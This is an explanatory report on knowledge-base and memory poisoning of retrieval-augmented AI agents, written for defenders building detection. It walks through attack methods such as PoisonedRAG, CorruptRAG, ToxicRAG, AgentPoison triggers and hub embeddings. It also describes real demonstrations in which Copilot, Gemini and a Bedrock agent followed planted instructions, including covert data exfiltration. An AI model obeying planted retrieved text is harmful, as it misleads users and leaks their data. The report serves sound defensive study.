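# Knowledge base poisoning in retrieval-augmented agents, and detecting it without a stable baseline

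## How a retrieval-augmented agent uses documents, and what counts as poisoning

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a language model looks up text in an outside store before answering a question and uses that text to write the answer. What a model learns in training stops at one date and rarely includes a company's private files. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default remedy, because further training requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and can degrade what the model already does well. With RAG, an operator can give the model a new price list by adding it to the store, without changing the model. Anyone else who can get a document into the store can influence the model's answers in the same way.

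Tang and colleagues distinguish retrieval-augmented agents from fixed RAG systems, in which the designer decides in advance when a search happens. In an agent, the model chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for and how often. The agent may also use tools, such as one that issues refunds, and keep a memory of earlier work. Its corpus, or knowledge base, is all the documents and memory entries it can retrieve.

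In knowledge base poisoning, an attacker plants or alters text in the agent's corpus so that the agent will later give an answer or take an action the attacker chose. Many detection methods look for unusual text or for unusual changes in how often the agent retrieves it. These methods need a baseline for what is normal, which is hard to establish when users ask about all sorts of topics and staff legitimately change the documents every week.

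### One query through the system

Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent on a corpus of 1,000,000 passages, taken from manuals, policy pages, old support tickets and the agent's own notes. Customers send the agent 10,000 queries a day, and it fetches five passages for each.

Before any customer asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, also called chunks, because a whole manual is too large to search or show to the model as one unit. The simplest method slides a fixed-length window along the text, with some overlap between passages. Tang and colleagues note that this is fast and predictable but splits content mid-thought. For example, a returns policy may end up with its general rule in one passage and its exception for opened laptops in the next. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar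 meanings lie close together, and the system stores these lists in an index.

Now a customer asks whether an opened laptop can go back. In the standard procedure, which Kim (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, sets out, the system embeds the question with the same model and fetches the *k* passages most similar to it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a stored text *T* for a question *Q* as

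S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders that produce the two embeddings (they may be one and the same) and Sim is a measure of closeness. A common choice is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Top-k retrieval returns the *k* texts with the highest scores; for the support agent, *k* is 5.

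Plain top-k retrieval ranks passages relative to each other, so it returns five even when nothing in the store answers the question. A new passage only has to beat the fifth-best score to be included, and that score is low for subjects the company has written little about.

Many systems add a second search that matches exact words, which is more reliable for product codes and proper names, and merge the two rankings. Some then run a reranker, a slower model that reorders the candidates. Either step can change which five passages the system selects.

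The system pastes the top-ranked passages into the prompt, next to the operator's instructions and the customer's question. A sentence from a retrieved manual therefore reaches the model in the same stream of text as a sentence from the operator, and nothing reliably separates evidence from commands. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks issued by the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. After processing the prompt, the model answers the question or takes an action, such as opening a return or searching again for more information.

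When the agent searches again, it writes the search text itself. Even the first search may use a rewritten question, or a hypothetical answer that the model writes because documents tend to resemble answers more than questions. The company therefore has to watch both the questions customers typed and the searches that reached the index.

The agent may also write to its store. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) covers memories that agents both read and write. Suppose the laptop's owner mentions that business customers get sixty days to return goods. The agent saves the customer's remark as a note without checking it, and the system embeds the note as a passage. If all conversations share one memory, the system may retrieve that note alongside or instead of the official policy the next time somebody asks about returns.

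Ten thousand queries a day with five passages each fill 50,000 retrieval slots, where a slot is one passage's place in one query's context. (This assumes one search per query; an agent that searches twice fills twice as many.) If the slots were spread evenly over the corpus of a million passages, each passage would be retrieved once every twenty days. Real use is far from even, but however the slots are distributed, at least 950,000 passages are not retrieved on any given day. A poisoned passage among them does no harm that day and does not appear in that day's retrieval log.

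### What counts as poisoning

Poisoning means deliberately adding or altering content in the corpus so that the agent later answers or acts as the attacker wants. The content can be a false statement, a hidden instruction, or both. The *RAG Poisoning* entry in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE, includes both forms. An attacker may also plant text that makes the agent refuse legitimate questions.

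An attacker needs little more than a way to add text to the knowledge base. *RAGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against planted falsehoods, assumes an adversary who can add text through user-generated content, wiki edits or crawled web pages, but cannot change the model's weights, the users' queries or the prompt. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot read the stored texts or query the model. Little research on defence focuses on stored content. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 135 studies by the point at which each attack or defence first acts. Of 64 attack papers, 42 start by corrupting stored content, while four of 56 defence papers work mainly on protecting that content or tracing a failure back to it.

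In training-data poisoning, as MITRE's *Poison Training Data* describes it, the adversary tampers with the data or labels from which a model learns, and so embeds a weakness in the model itself. Deleting the bad document afterwards does not help, because its effect is already in the weights. Knowledge base poisoning leaves the weights unchanged, and the poison is in a passage that someone can find, read and delete. It stops working once no copy can be retrieved, though whatever the agent wrote or did under its influence can still have effects. Terminology varies, which matters to anyone searching the literature or filing an incident. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues limits "poisoning attacks" to the training stage, and their taxonomy lists knowledge base poisoning under indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants content for the model to take in later.

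An instruction typed into a conversation counts as poisoning only if the agent saves it to a memory that later conversations draw on. Without that step, a customer who tells the support agent to ignore its rules and grant a refund is attacking through the prompt, and the direct effects end with that conversation. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers both cases as subtypes, "Thread" and "Memory", but only the memory case meets the definition used here. Similarly, a hostile web page that the agent reads once through a browser can do damage, but it doesn't poison the corpus unless the agent or its operator stores the text.

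Poisoning is hardest to distinguish from an honest document that happens to be wrong. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how much harm such documents do with no attacker present. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official sources with dates show that a once-correct answer no longer holds. They then gave models an outdated document on questions that the same models had answered correctly without help. Even with no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model answered 30% of these questions wrong and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, was no safer. One outdated document per question overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

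By contrast, models followed matched, up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials. The operator wants the model to rely on what it retrieves, but that reliance is also why a bad passage works.

In another test, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of the reversals and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, leaving the old document identical. The document was right on the earlier date and out of date on the later one. The models barely reacted to the dates alone. When the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched answers correctly in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on whether the notice was written as prose or as a table. Deciding whether the advice still applied therefore required information from outside the advice itself.

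An honest but outdated document differs from poison in intent and source, but the text may be identical. Suppose the support agent starts quoting last year's returns policy. An employee may have forgotten to remove the old page, or someone who profits from lax returns may have put it back on purpose. No check that examines only the wording can distinguish these cases. Investigators can distinguish them using the passage's provenance (the record of where it came from, who wrote it and when it entered the knowledge base) and any evidence of motive. The customer gets a wrong answer in both cases, so an alarm on a stale page is useful even though it counts as a false alarm in a test for poisoning.

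### Anomaly detection and how to score it

Anomaly detection is the search for items that depart from a pattern. It needs a baseline that describes normal queries, retrievals or documents, a score that measures how far a new item is from that baseline, and a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. For the support agent, the baseline might be the average number of slots each passage filled per day over the past month. The score would then be today's count divided by that average, and the threshold might be ten.

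The method finds what is unusual, which is not always poisoning. A product recall, for example, will send thousands of customers to a page that nobody read the week before. The method can also miss poisoning that looks normal. Xu and colleagues point out that recent attacks use fluent text that fits its surroundings, while many defences still assume that poisoned text looks out of place. How well a given detector copes has to be measured, and all the measures are calculated from counts of four kinds of outcome.

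Imagine that 100 of the support agent's million passages are poisoned. That would be a serious attack: Zou and colleagues planted five passages per target question among 2,681,468 clean texts and obtained the chosen answer on 97% of the questions, so 100 passages could cover twenty questions. A detector scans the whole corpus, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
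| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned passages that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%; the remaining 10% is the miss rate. The false-positive rate is the share of clean passages that it flags, here 9,999 of 999,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged passages that are poisoned, here 90 of 10,089, or 0.9%. An analyst would therefore review about 112 flagged passages for each poisoned one found.

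Recall uses only the poisoned row of the table and the false-positive rate uses only the clean row, so neither depends on the proportion of the corpus that is poison. Precision uses both rows, so it depends heavily on that proportion. The experiments in *RAGuard* use corpora that are 5–30% poison. At 5%, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate as the one in the table would have a precision of 83%.

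The number of false alarms also depends on the unit being counted. A 1% false-positive rate means about 10,000 passages to review after a full scan if it applies to the corpus, or about 500 false alarms a day if it applies to each filled retrieval slot.

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold for flagging text. Lowering the threshold catches more poison but also flags more clean text. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) describes this trade-off as a curve of recall against the false-positive rate. The operating point is the point on that curve for the threshold the deployed system uses. AUROC, the area under the curve, summarizes all possible thresholds as the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores above a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

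Papers often report AUROC because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it can overstate how useful a detector is. In the table, each of the 90 flagged poisoned passages scored higher than each of the 989,901 unflagged clean ones. Those pairs alone bring the detector's AUROC to at least 0.90 × 0.99, or 0.89, even though more than 99 in 100 of its alarms are false.

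## Listing the ways documents enter the corpus

A write path is any route for text to enter the corpus. A list of the kinds of content in the support agent's corpus, such as manuals, policy pages, old tickets and the agent's own notes, can miss some write paths because one kind can arrive by several routes. Staff may save some manuals to a shared drive, while a crawler (a program that fetches web pages on a schedule) copies others from manufacturers' websites and suppliers email the rest. A stranger who cannot open the shared drive may well be able to send an email, though any planted text must still be retrieved and influence the model to have an effect.

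The company can get a more complete list by working backwards from the index. It looks up every account, scheduled job and access key that can add or change passages, then traces each one back to the people who can write the text it carries. For example, a nightly import may run under a single well-guarded account but carry text from anyone who has ever filed a ticket. For each path, the company records who can write the text, what review happens before indexing, how soon the text becomes retrievable and what provenance information is kept.

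A random sample of stored passages is then used to test the list. If nobody can trace a sampled passage to a path on the list, a path is missing. A sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one passage from a forgotten path that supplied 1% of the corpus. For a path that supplied 100 of the million passages, the chance is about 3%. Sampling will therefore probably miss small paths, so the review of permissions has to find them.

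### Web pages, files and messages

Anyone who can edit a public wiki can write to every corpus that copies it. On other websites, the owner controls the main text but often not the comments below it. Microsoft (2026), reporting on companies that try to plant advertising in AI assistants' memories, warned that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust its comments and forum posts. A crawler with a list of approved sites has the same weakness. Text becomes retrievable at the next crawl. If the crawler fetches a vandalised wiki page, the bad version stays in the corpus until the crawler returns, even if volunteers repaired the page within the hour. The corpus usually keeps the web address and the date of the fetch, but not the name of the person who made the edit, unless the crawler also saves the page's history.

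A hostile colleague can poison a shared drive with one document, although shared drives look safer because only colleagues and invited guests can write to them. In August 2024 Tamir Ishay Sharbat of Zenity Labs, a security research group, demonstrated this in *RAG Poisoning: All You Need is One Document*, using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers from a company's files and emails. A fictional employee, Jane, wrote a Word file with a false claim about who would be Microsoft's next chief executive and shared it with a co-worker, Kris. Copilot's search indexed the file without Kris accepting it. When Kris asked who the next chief executive was, Copilot gave Jane's answer. It also displayed the source, and a close look showed that Jane had written it. *ConfusedPilot* (2024), a demonstration by other researchers, also used documents shared inside a company to make Copilot give colleagues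 wrong answers.

Email is open to anyone who knows an address, and Copilot takes received emails into its retrieval store. PromptRiskDB's *Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider* describes a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack), also from August 2024, in which Zenity's researchers used this route. They sent an email containing an attacker's bank details, worded so that Copilot would retrieve it when an employee looked up details for a wire transfer. The email also manipulated the document reference in Copilot's answer. The model's own citations are therefore poor evidence of where a claim came from, and an operator should take provenance from the store's records, such as the sender and arrival time. Workplace chat can be just as open. Bargury (2024), in a conference talk for Zenity, included Microsoft Teams messages from other organisations among the ways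 into Copilot.

Support tickets contain text written by both outsiders and staff. An employee reads each ticket to solve the customer's problem, not to check the customer's claims. Import normally keeps the ticket number and the customer's address. However, when the software splits a ticket into passages, it can separate a customer's statement about refunds from the line that shows who wrote it. The statement may then read like an answer from the company.

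GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, worked through several of these paths. *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025) quotes the steps from Noma, the security company that found the flaw. The attacker shares a Google Doc, calendar invitation or email that contains hidden instructions. Later, an employee runs a routine search, such as one for budget plans, and the system retrieves the planted item along with genuine ones, without the employee having to open it. Gemini follows the instructions and searches the company's mail, calendars and documents. Its answer includes a link to an image on the attacker's server, and the employee's browser sends the findings there when it tries to load the image.

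Noma demonstrated the attack on video. It reported the flaw to Google in June 2025, and the two companies resolved it by November, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. Incident databases can fail to distinguish such a demonstration from a real attack. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) classes the flaw as a hazard in its note on one news report, because the fix came before any harm occurred, but its note on another report describes direct harm from leaked company data.

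Customers can also upload files, such as receipts or manuals. A virus scan looks for harmful code, so it will pass a PDF that contains a false returns policy. The risk depends mainly on who can retrieve the file afterwards. If the system shows each upload only to the customer who supplied it, an attacker has to persuade a victim to upload the poisoned file. When all uploads go into the shared corpus, an attacker can upload the file directly and affect the answers other customers receive.

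Documents can also enter the corpus through downloaded datasets. Platforms such as Hugging Face host collections with ready-made embeddings, so users do not have to compute their own. Whoever prepared the collection chose both the text and the embeddings used to find it. Because the search compares only embeddings, one that does not match its text could make a passage surface for unrelated questions, and a reviewer who reads the passage would see nothing wrong with it. Recomputing the embeddings on import removes the mismatch but not any falsehoods in the text. Thousands of passages may become retrievable on the day of import, and often the only record of their origin is the dataset's name and version.

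### How a web page or a conversation becomes a memory

Agents with long-term memory save much of what they read through tools. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced this process in a 2025 demonstration with a travel-booking assistant built on Amazon Bedrock Agents.

The attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a link. The assistant fetches the page, which contains instructions that a human visitor cannot see, and replies normally. When the session ends, a language model summarises the conversation for the assistant's memory. Its input includes everything the tools returned, including the page, and in the demonstration the hidden text caused the model to copy the attacker's instructions into the summary. Developers can keep summaries for up to 365 days, and Bedrock places them among the assistant's own instructions in later sessions. When the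 user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant booked it and secretly sent the details to the attacker's server.

The summary put the planted instructions under an invented topic, "validation goal", so anyone reading the memory would have seen a goal from an earlier conversation rather than a quotation from a web page. Each user had a separate memory, which confined the damage to one person. Unit 42 had left Bedrock's protective filters off, and Amazon says that turning on the filter for prompt attacks protects against them effectively.

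Poisoned records can also enter an agent's memory through ordinary conversation. MINJA, a memory-injection attack presented at a 2025 research conference, requires only normal queries from someone with no special access. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* cites reported success rates of more than 95% for getting the poisoned record into memory and more than 70% for achieving the attack's aim. It adds that a January 2026 paper called the conditions idealised. The danger is greatest where users share one memory, because otherwise attackers using their own accounts mostly poison their own memory.

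Microsoft's report documents real-world attempts to change what AI assistants remember. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The companies had put most of these behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning. All the senders were real businesses promoting themselves, and they could install ready-made tools for doing this.

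These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many memories changed. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported earlier in its own Copilot no longer worked. The report does show that outsiders with a commercial motive are already trying this path. It also shows a weakness in provenance, because the request arrives through the user's message box and may be logged as something the user asked for.

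### How often poison gets into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts memory writes by what triggers them. An agent may save something because a piece of text tells it to, as with the summary buttons. It may have standing instructions to save whatever seems relevant, so it can save a plausible false statement that contains no command. It may save a summary of a conversation when the session ends or the text grows too long, as Unit 42's assistant did. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, including any step an attacker slipped into the task.

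The study names nine weaknesses that leave these channels open. Some are limits of the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or identify a statement's source. Others are in the prompts, where rules about what to save are vague and summaries treat all sources alike. The rest are in the surrounding software, which typically stores whatever the model selects without a further check.

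To measure the effect, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases covering six kinds of attack. Each case places one hostile text in material the agent handles during a task, such as a web page, an email or a file. The researchers then inspected the agent's memory. If the text had been stored there, they asked a related question in a new session and checked whether the stored entry influenced the response. They tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

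OpenClaw stored the poison in 34.25% of cases and HERMES in 66.67%. When the poison was in memory, it influenced the later session 17.40% of the time in OpenClaw and 64.70% in HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of roughly 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to policy, because HERMES saves more readily and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The difference in storage rates was widest for false statements presented as ordinary facts, which OpenClaw stored 8% of the time and HERMES 65%.

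When used to screen incoming text, PromptArmor, the best of four existing prompt-injection detectors, flagged 68% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught 84% of those with recognisable signs in the text, such as an explicit command to remember something, but only 43% of those that looked like legitimate content. An entry of "prompt-injection filter" in the review column does not mean that anyone has checked the facts.

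Dash and colleagues conclude that generous write and retrieval policies, which help agents with long tasks, also help attackers. Their benchmark measures only the benefit to attackers, and comparing two agents cannot isolate the effect of the policy because the agents differ in other ways too. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text directly, labeled as untrusted outside data, instead of letting the agent fetch it.

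Other designs store almost everything. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested five memory agents, each on four models. After the agents had processed five days of simulated office work, the researchers sent them hostile emails and calendar invitations. The planted text reached memory about 98% of the time. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite content before saving it, ever failed to preserve it. The average activation rate, or how often the text then changed what the agent did, was about 60%.

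*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that follows the poison for longer and compares five memory systems. It has 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. The agent does each task in a separate session, retrieving from memory before it starts and writing to memory when it finishes. In the main experiments, the researchers added one hostile text to one tool result in the first session and then let the agent carry on. The table gives the results for the 93 sequences that stay within one subject area, with the agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

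| Memory system | Poison stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried out the attack | Sequences with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |

Four of the five memory systems almost always stored the hostile text, so most of the differences between them arose after storage. Graphiti, for example, kept the full text of an episode but retrieved short facts drawn from it. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts omitted the malicious content. When the researchers tailored the hostile text to each system, the share of later tasks in which agents carried out the attack rose to between 9% and 46%.

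The poison also spread when an agent retrieved the hostile text, acted on it, and wrote a note that described its actions and carried the instruction forward. This happened in all five systems. The provenance of such a note leads to one of the agent's own sessions, so an investigator has to trace what the agent retrieved in that session to find the original source.

A memory already full of harmless material gave some protection. In 31 of the sequences, the researchers first loaded about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation into memory. Retrieval of the poison fell in every system, and the attack succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never in Letta. But with Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

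These runs also offer some evidence on whether better performance comes with weaker security, because Yang and colleagues tested how well each system could answer questions about the old conversations. A-MEM and Memora did best, with 77% and 75% correct, and they were also the two systems in which the attack reached the most tasks. The other three scored between 64% and 70%. The recall scores fit the conclusion of Dash and colleagues, but the task completion rates do not, since Graphiti completed the most tasks (83%) although the attack reached only 1.5% of them. With five systems this is weak evidence at most, but an operator may not have to accept the most permissive memory to get a useful agent.

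### The list for the support agent

The list below fills in the details for the imaginary support company. It starts with the paths most open to outsiders, where the company should expect text from people it cannot identify. The agent's notes come first because the agent can take notes on anything it reads, so anyone who can reach another path may also reach the notes, with even less review. The shared drive comes last, but tampering there can still do harm. The drive holds the official returns policy, and a contractor who altered that page could mislead more customers than a stranger with a forum account.

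| Write path | Who can write | Review before indexing | When retrievable | Provenance that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own notes | Anyone who chats with the agent, or whose text it reads | None | End of the conversation | Conversation number and time, but not the original source of a claim |
| Emails and support tickets | Anyone with an email address | Staff answer the ticket without checking its claims | Night after the ticket closes | Sender, ticket number and dates |
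| Crawled user forum and public wiki | Anyone with a free account | Moderators, usually after publication | Next weekly crawl | Web address and fetch date, but no author |
| Customer uploads | Any customer with an order | Virus scan only | Within minutes | Customer account, file name and time |
| Saved tool outputs | Owners of the websites and services the agent consults | None | As soon as the agent saves them | Tool, web address and time |
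| Downloaded repair dataset with embeddings | The publisher and its contributors | One spot check of the text | Day of import | Dataset name and version |
| Shared drive with policy pages and manuals | Staff, contractors and invited guests | A manager approves policy pages; nobody checks other files | Within an hour | Author, edit history and sharing record |

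## Working out what a poisoned document must do and what trace it leaves

Planting a document through one of these write paths does not by itself change any answer. Zou and colleagues, who published the attack PoisonedRAG in 2024, derived two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet. Under the retrieval condition, the search has to return the passage for the question the attacker has chosen. Under the generation condition, the model has to give the attacker's answer once the passage is in its context. The attack success rate is then roughly

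attack success rate = P(retrieved) × P(adopted | retrieved)

where the second factor is the share of retrievals after which the model adopts the claim. Meeting the retrieval condition can leave traces in similarity scores and retrieval logs. Meeting the generation condition can leave them in the passage's wording and in the agent's answers.

### Retrieval without adoption, and adoption without retrieval

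Zou and colleagues compared PoisonedRAG with texts designed for only one of the two conditions. They used Natural Questions, a benchmark whose corpus comes from Wikipedia, and planted five texts for each of 100 questions. The model PaLM 2 then answered each question from the top five retrieved texts.

| Planted text | Share of the five retrieved texts that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
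| The question itself, with no claim | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters tuned to match questions | 99% | 1% |
| A string tuned to produce the answer, ignoring retrieval | 0% | 2% |
| A false statement, ignoring retrieval | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG | 96% | 97% |

Copies of the question and tuned random characters nearly always reached the model but hardly ever produced the attacker's answer, because they contained no claim for the model to adopt. Ordinary false statements did much better, although they were not written to match the search. On HotpotQA, another benchmark built on Wikipedia, such statements filled 99% of the slots and succeeded on every question. A passage may therefore be poisoned even if it does not resemble any customer's question.

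PoisonedRAG's basic version joins the wording of the question to a false statement written by a language model. Zou and colleagues tried it on eight models and three benchmarks, with 2.7 to 8.8 million clean texts. The attacker had no access to the retriever, and the attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time. Automatic scoring slightly overstated the success rate. When the researchers read GPT-4's answers on Natural Questions themselves, they counted 92% as successes instead of 97%.

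Those models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may resist better, but GPT-5.5 was no safer in the stale-document tests described earlier.

An attacker rarely knows exactly how customers will phrase a question. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much that matters for retrieval, but not for answers, using 623 questions on two small corpora of scientific and medical documents. When they planted five documents per question, each containing the full question, a modern embedding model ranked at least one of the five in the top ten every time.

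They then tested an attacker who knew only part of the question. For each of 162 longer questions, they planted documents containing two terms chosen at random from it, about a fifth of its meaningful words. A search that combined word matching with a simple form of meaning-based matching returned at least one of these documents in the top ten for 39.5% of the questions, rising to 89.5% with four terms. An attacker who can guess the subject and a few likely words therefore has a fair chance of meeting the retrieval condition, at least in a corpus of about 5,000 documents.

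Planted documents also push genuine ones out of the search results. In the same combined search, 66.3% of the questions on the scientific corpus had at least one relevant document in the top ten before the attack. Five planted documents containing the full question reduced this to 54.7%. In all of that 54.7%, planted documents appeared alongside the relevant ones, so a model would have had to choose between them.

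### From five documents to one

PoisonedRAG normally avoids that choice by filling almost every retrieval slot. This requires several new passages that address the same question and agree with each other, which leaves a trace. Later attacks use a single document and rely on its wording to make the model favor it over the other retrieved passages.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested PoisonedRAG with only one poisoned text per question. Its success rate fell to between 48% and 83%, although the search still returned the text almost every time. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, also plants one text per question and succeeded on 84–98% of questions across three benchmarks and four GPT models. The text describes the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current. The attacker therefore has to know the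 correct answer, but can usually get it easily by asking the system.

One version of CorruptRAG follows a fixed template. The other has a language model rewrite that template as continuous prose, which is meant to influence answers to related questions too. Neither became much less effective when Zhang and colleagues raised the number of retrieved texts from five to thirty, so adding genuine passages to the context was not enough on its own to counter the false one.

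*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) replaced the bare assertion with a story. The poisoned document acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it and credits the new answer to several authorities. With one such document per question, the attack succeeded between 61% and 91% of the time on four small open models.

The small test corpus made the planted documents easier to retrieve. For Natural Questions, it held 100 planted documents and only 115–127 clean ones, compared with more than 2.6 million in the full benchmark. Each figure comes from a single run. In the same tests, the two versions of CorruptRAG succeeded on 28–77% of questions, well below the rates Zhang and colleagues reported. The two studies used different models, embedding models and scoring methods, so a success rate from one paper is weak evidence of how the attack would do on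 another system.

Comparisons within the ToxicRAG study are more informative. They show that an attack whose documents rank first more often can still change fewer answers. On Natural Questions, a PoisonedRAG text ranked first for 90% of questions, but the attack succeeded on only 30–46%. A ToxicRAG document ranked first for 47%, and that attack succeeded on 86–91%. The ranking figures count any planted document, including one written for a different question. A monitor that examines only the highest-scoring passage could miss the one that changes the answer.

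Both CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG imitate a genuine correction. When the support company shortens its returns period from thirty days to fourteen, its notice will also mention the old rule, call it out of date and name whoever approved the change. As with an outdated page, a reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether such a notice is genuine.

### Poison aimed at one question

PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG are all question-targeted attacks, in which each planted text is meant to change the answer to one question or a few closely related ones. This can leave only a small trace, as the support agent example shows.

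Suppose customers ask twice a day whether they can return an opened laptop, and an attacker plants one passage that the system retrieves both times. The passage fills 2 of the day's 50,000 retrieval slots, or 0.004%. The daily total of slots doesn't change, because a poisoned passage can enter the top five only by displacing another one. The number of queries also stays the same, because customers don't know about the change.

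Counting retrievals for each passage helps only a little. If the 50,000 slots were spread at random over the million passages, about 1,200 passages would be retrieved at least twice on any given day. Real traffic is uneven, so the number is probably higher. The planted passage would be one of them, and because it is new, it has no past average to compare with. If the questions that retrieve it arrive independently at an average of two a day, it would be missing from the log on about one day in seven (e⁻² ≈ 0.135).

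The change is much larger within the set of passages retrieved for that question. Two queries return five passages each, and the planted passage takes two of the ten slots, or 20%. PoisonedRAG's five passages would take all ten. The single planted passage pushes out the one that used to come fifth, and the agent starts giving a different answer. To notice this, the company has to compare results for the same question before and after the change, even though customers word it differently each time.

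Even a larger campaign can be hard to notice in the totals. An attacker who targeted twenty such questions with five passages each would fill at most 200 slots a day, or 0.4% of all slots.

### Poison that needs a trigger

Trigger-activated poison is retrieved only when a query contains a signal the attacker chose, usually a short phrase. AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) uses this method against agents that look up past examples before deciding what to do. The attacker plants examples that pair a query containing the phrase with a harmful action.

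The attack depends mostly on the choice of phrase. Adding the phrase to almost any query moves the query's embedding into a region far from ordinary entries, where the planted examples lie, so the search returns them. Queries without the phrase retrieve normal examples.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three agents, with these amounts of poison:

| Agent | Planted examples | Size of store | Share planted |
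|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 | 23,000 | 0.09% |
| Question answering | 4 | 10,000 | 0.04% |
| Health records | 2 | 700 | 0.29% |

The paper's summary gives an average attack success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. That rate is for retrieval. In 81.2% of tests with the phrase, the agent retrieved only planted examples. The harmful outcome followed in 62.6% of tests. For the health-records agent, more than 0.1% of the store was poisoned.

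Even the 62.6% may overstate the poison's effect. When Chen and colleagues tried a rival method on one version of the health-records agent, all the retrieved examples were planted ones in only 9% of tests, but they recorded the harmful outcome in 46%. Partly poisoned retrievals or the agent's own mistakes may explain the gap, and either could also have raised AgentPoison's figure.

On queries without the phrase, the agents' accuracy fell by an average of 0.74%, so routine checks of answer quality would probably not reveal the attack. Retrieval counts would not reveal it before the phrase appears either, because many other passages also go unretrieved each day. A planted passage's position in embedding space is more unusual, because the method places the planted entries close together and far from everything else.

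The attack has some demanding requirements. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write to the store and knew the embedding model's parameters, although phrases found with one embedding model often worked on others. Someone also has to enter the trigger phrase, which the attacker could do with the support agent by including it in a refund request. The query log would then contain the trigger next to an unusual set of retrieved passages, but only after the attack had begun.

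### Broad poison and hubs

Broad poison is meant to affect as many questions as possible, so the planted passages have to become hubs, which are retrieved for an unusually large share of different queries. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Black-Hole attack, which exploits the geometry of embeddings to create hubs even when the attacker doesn't know what users will ask.

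Treat each stored embedding as a random point, and let *V* be the total variance, summed over all dimensions. For two independent points *x* and *y*, and for the average *c* of *n* stored points, the mean squared distances are

E‖x − y‖² = 2V

E‖x − c‖² = (1 − 1/n)V ≈ V

where *x* in the second line is one of the stored points. A typical point is therefore about √2, or 1.4, times as far from another point as from the centre. In two or three dimensions this hardly matters, because some neighbour will usually lie closer than the centre does. With hundreds of dimensions, distances cluster tightly around their averages, and even the nearest neighbour may be farther away than the centre. The region around the centre is also almost empty in real collections. An embedding placed there has little competition and can become the nearest neighbour of a great many points.

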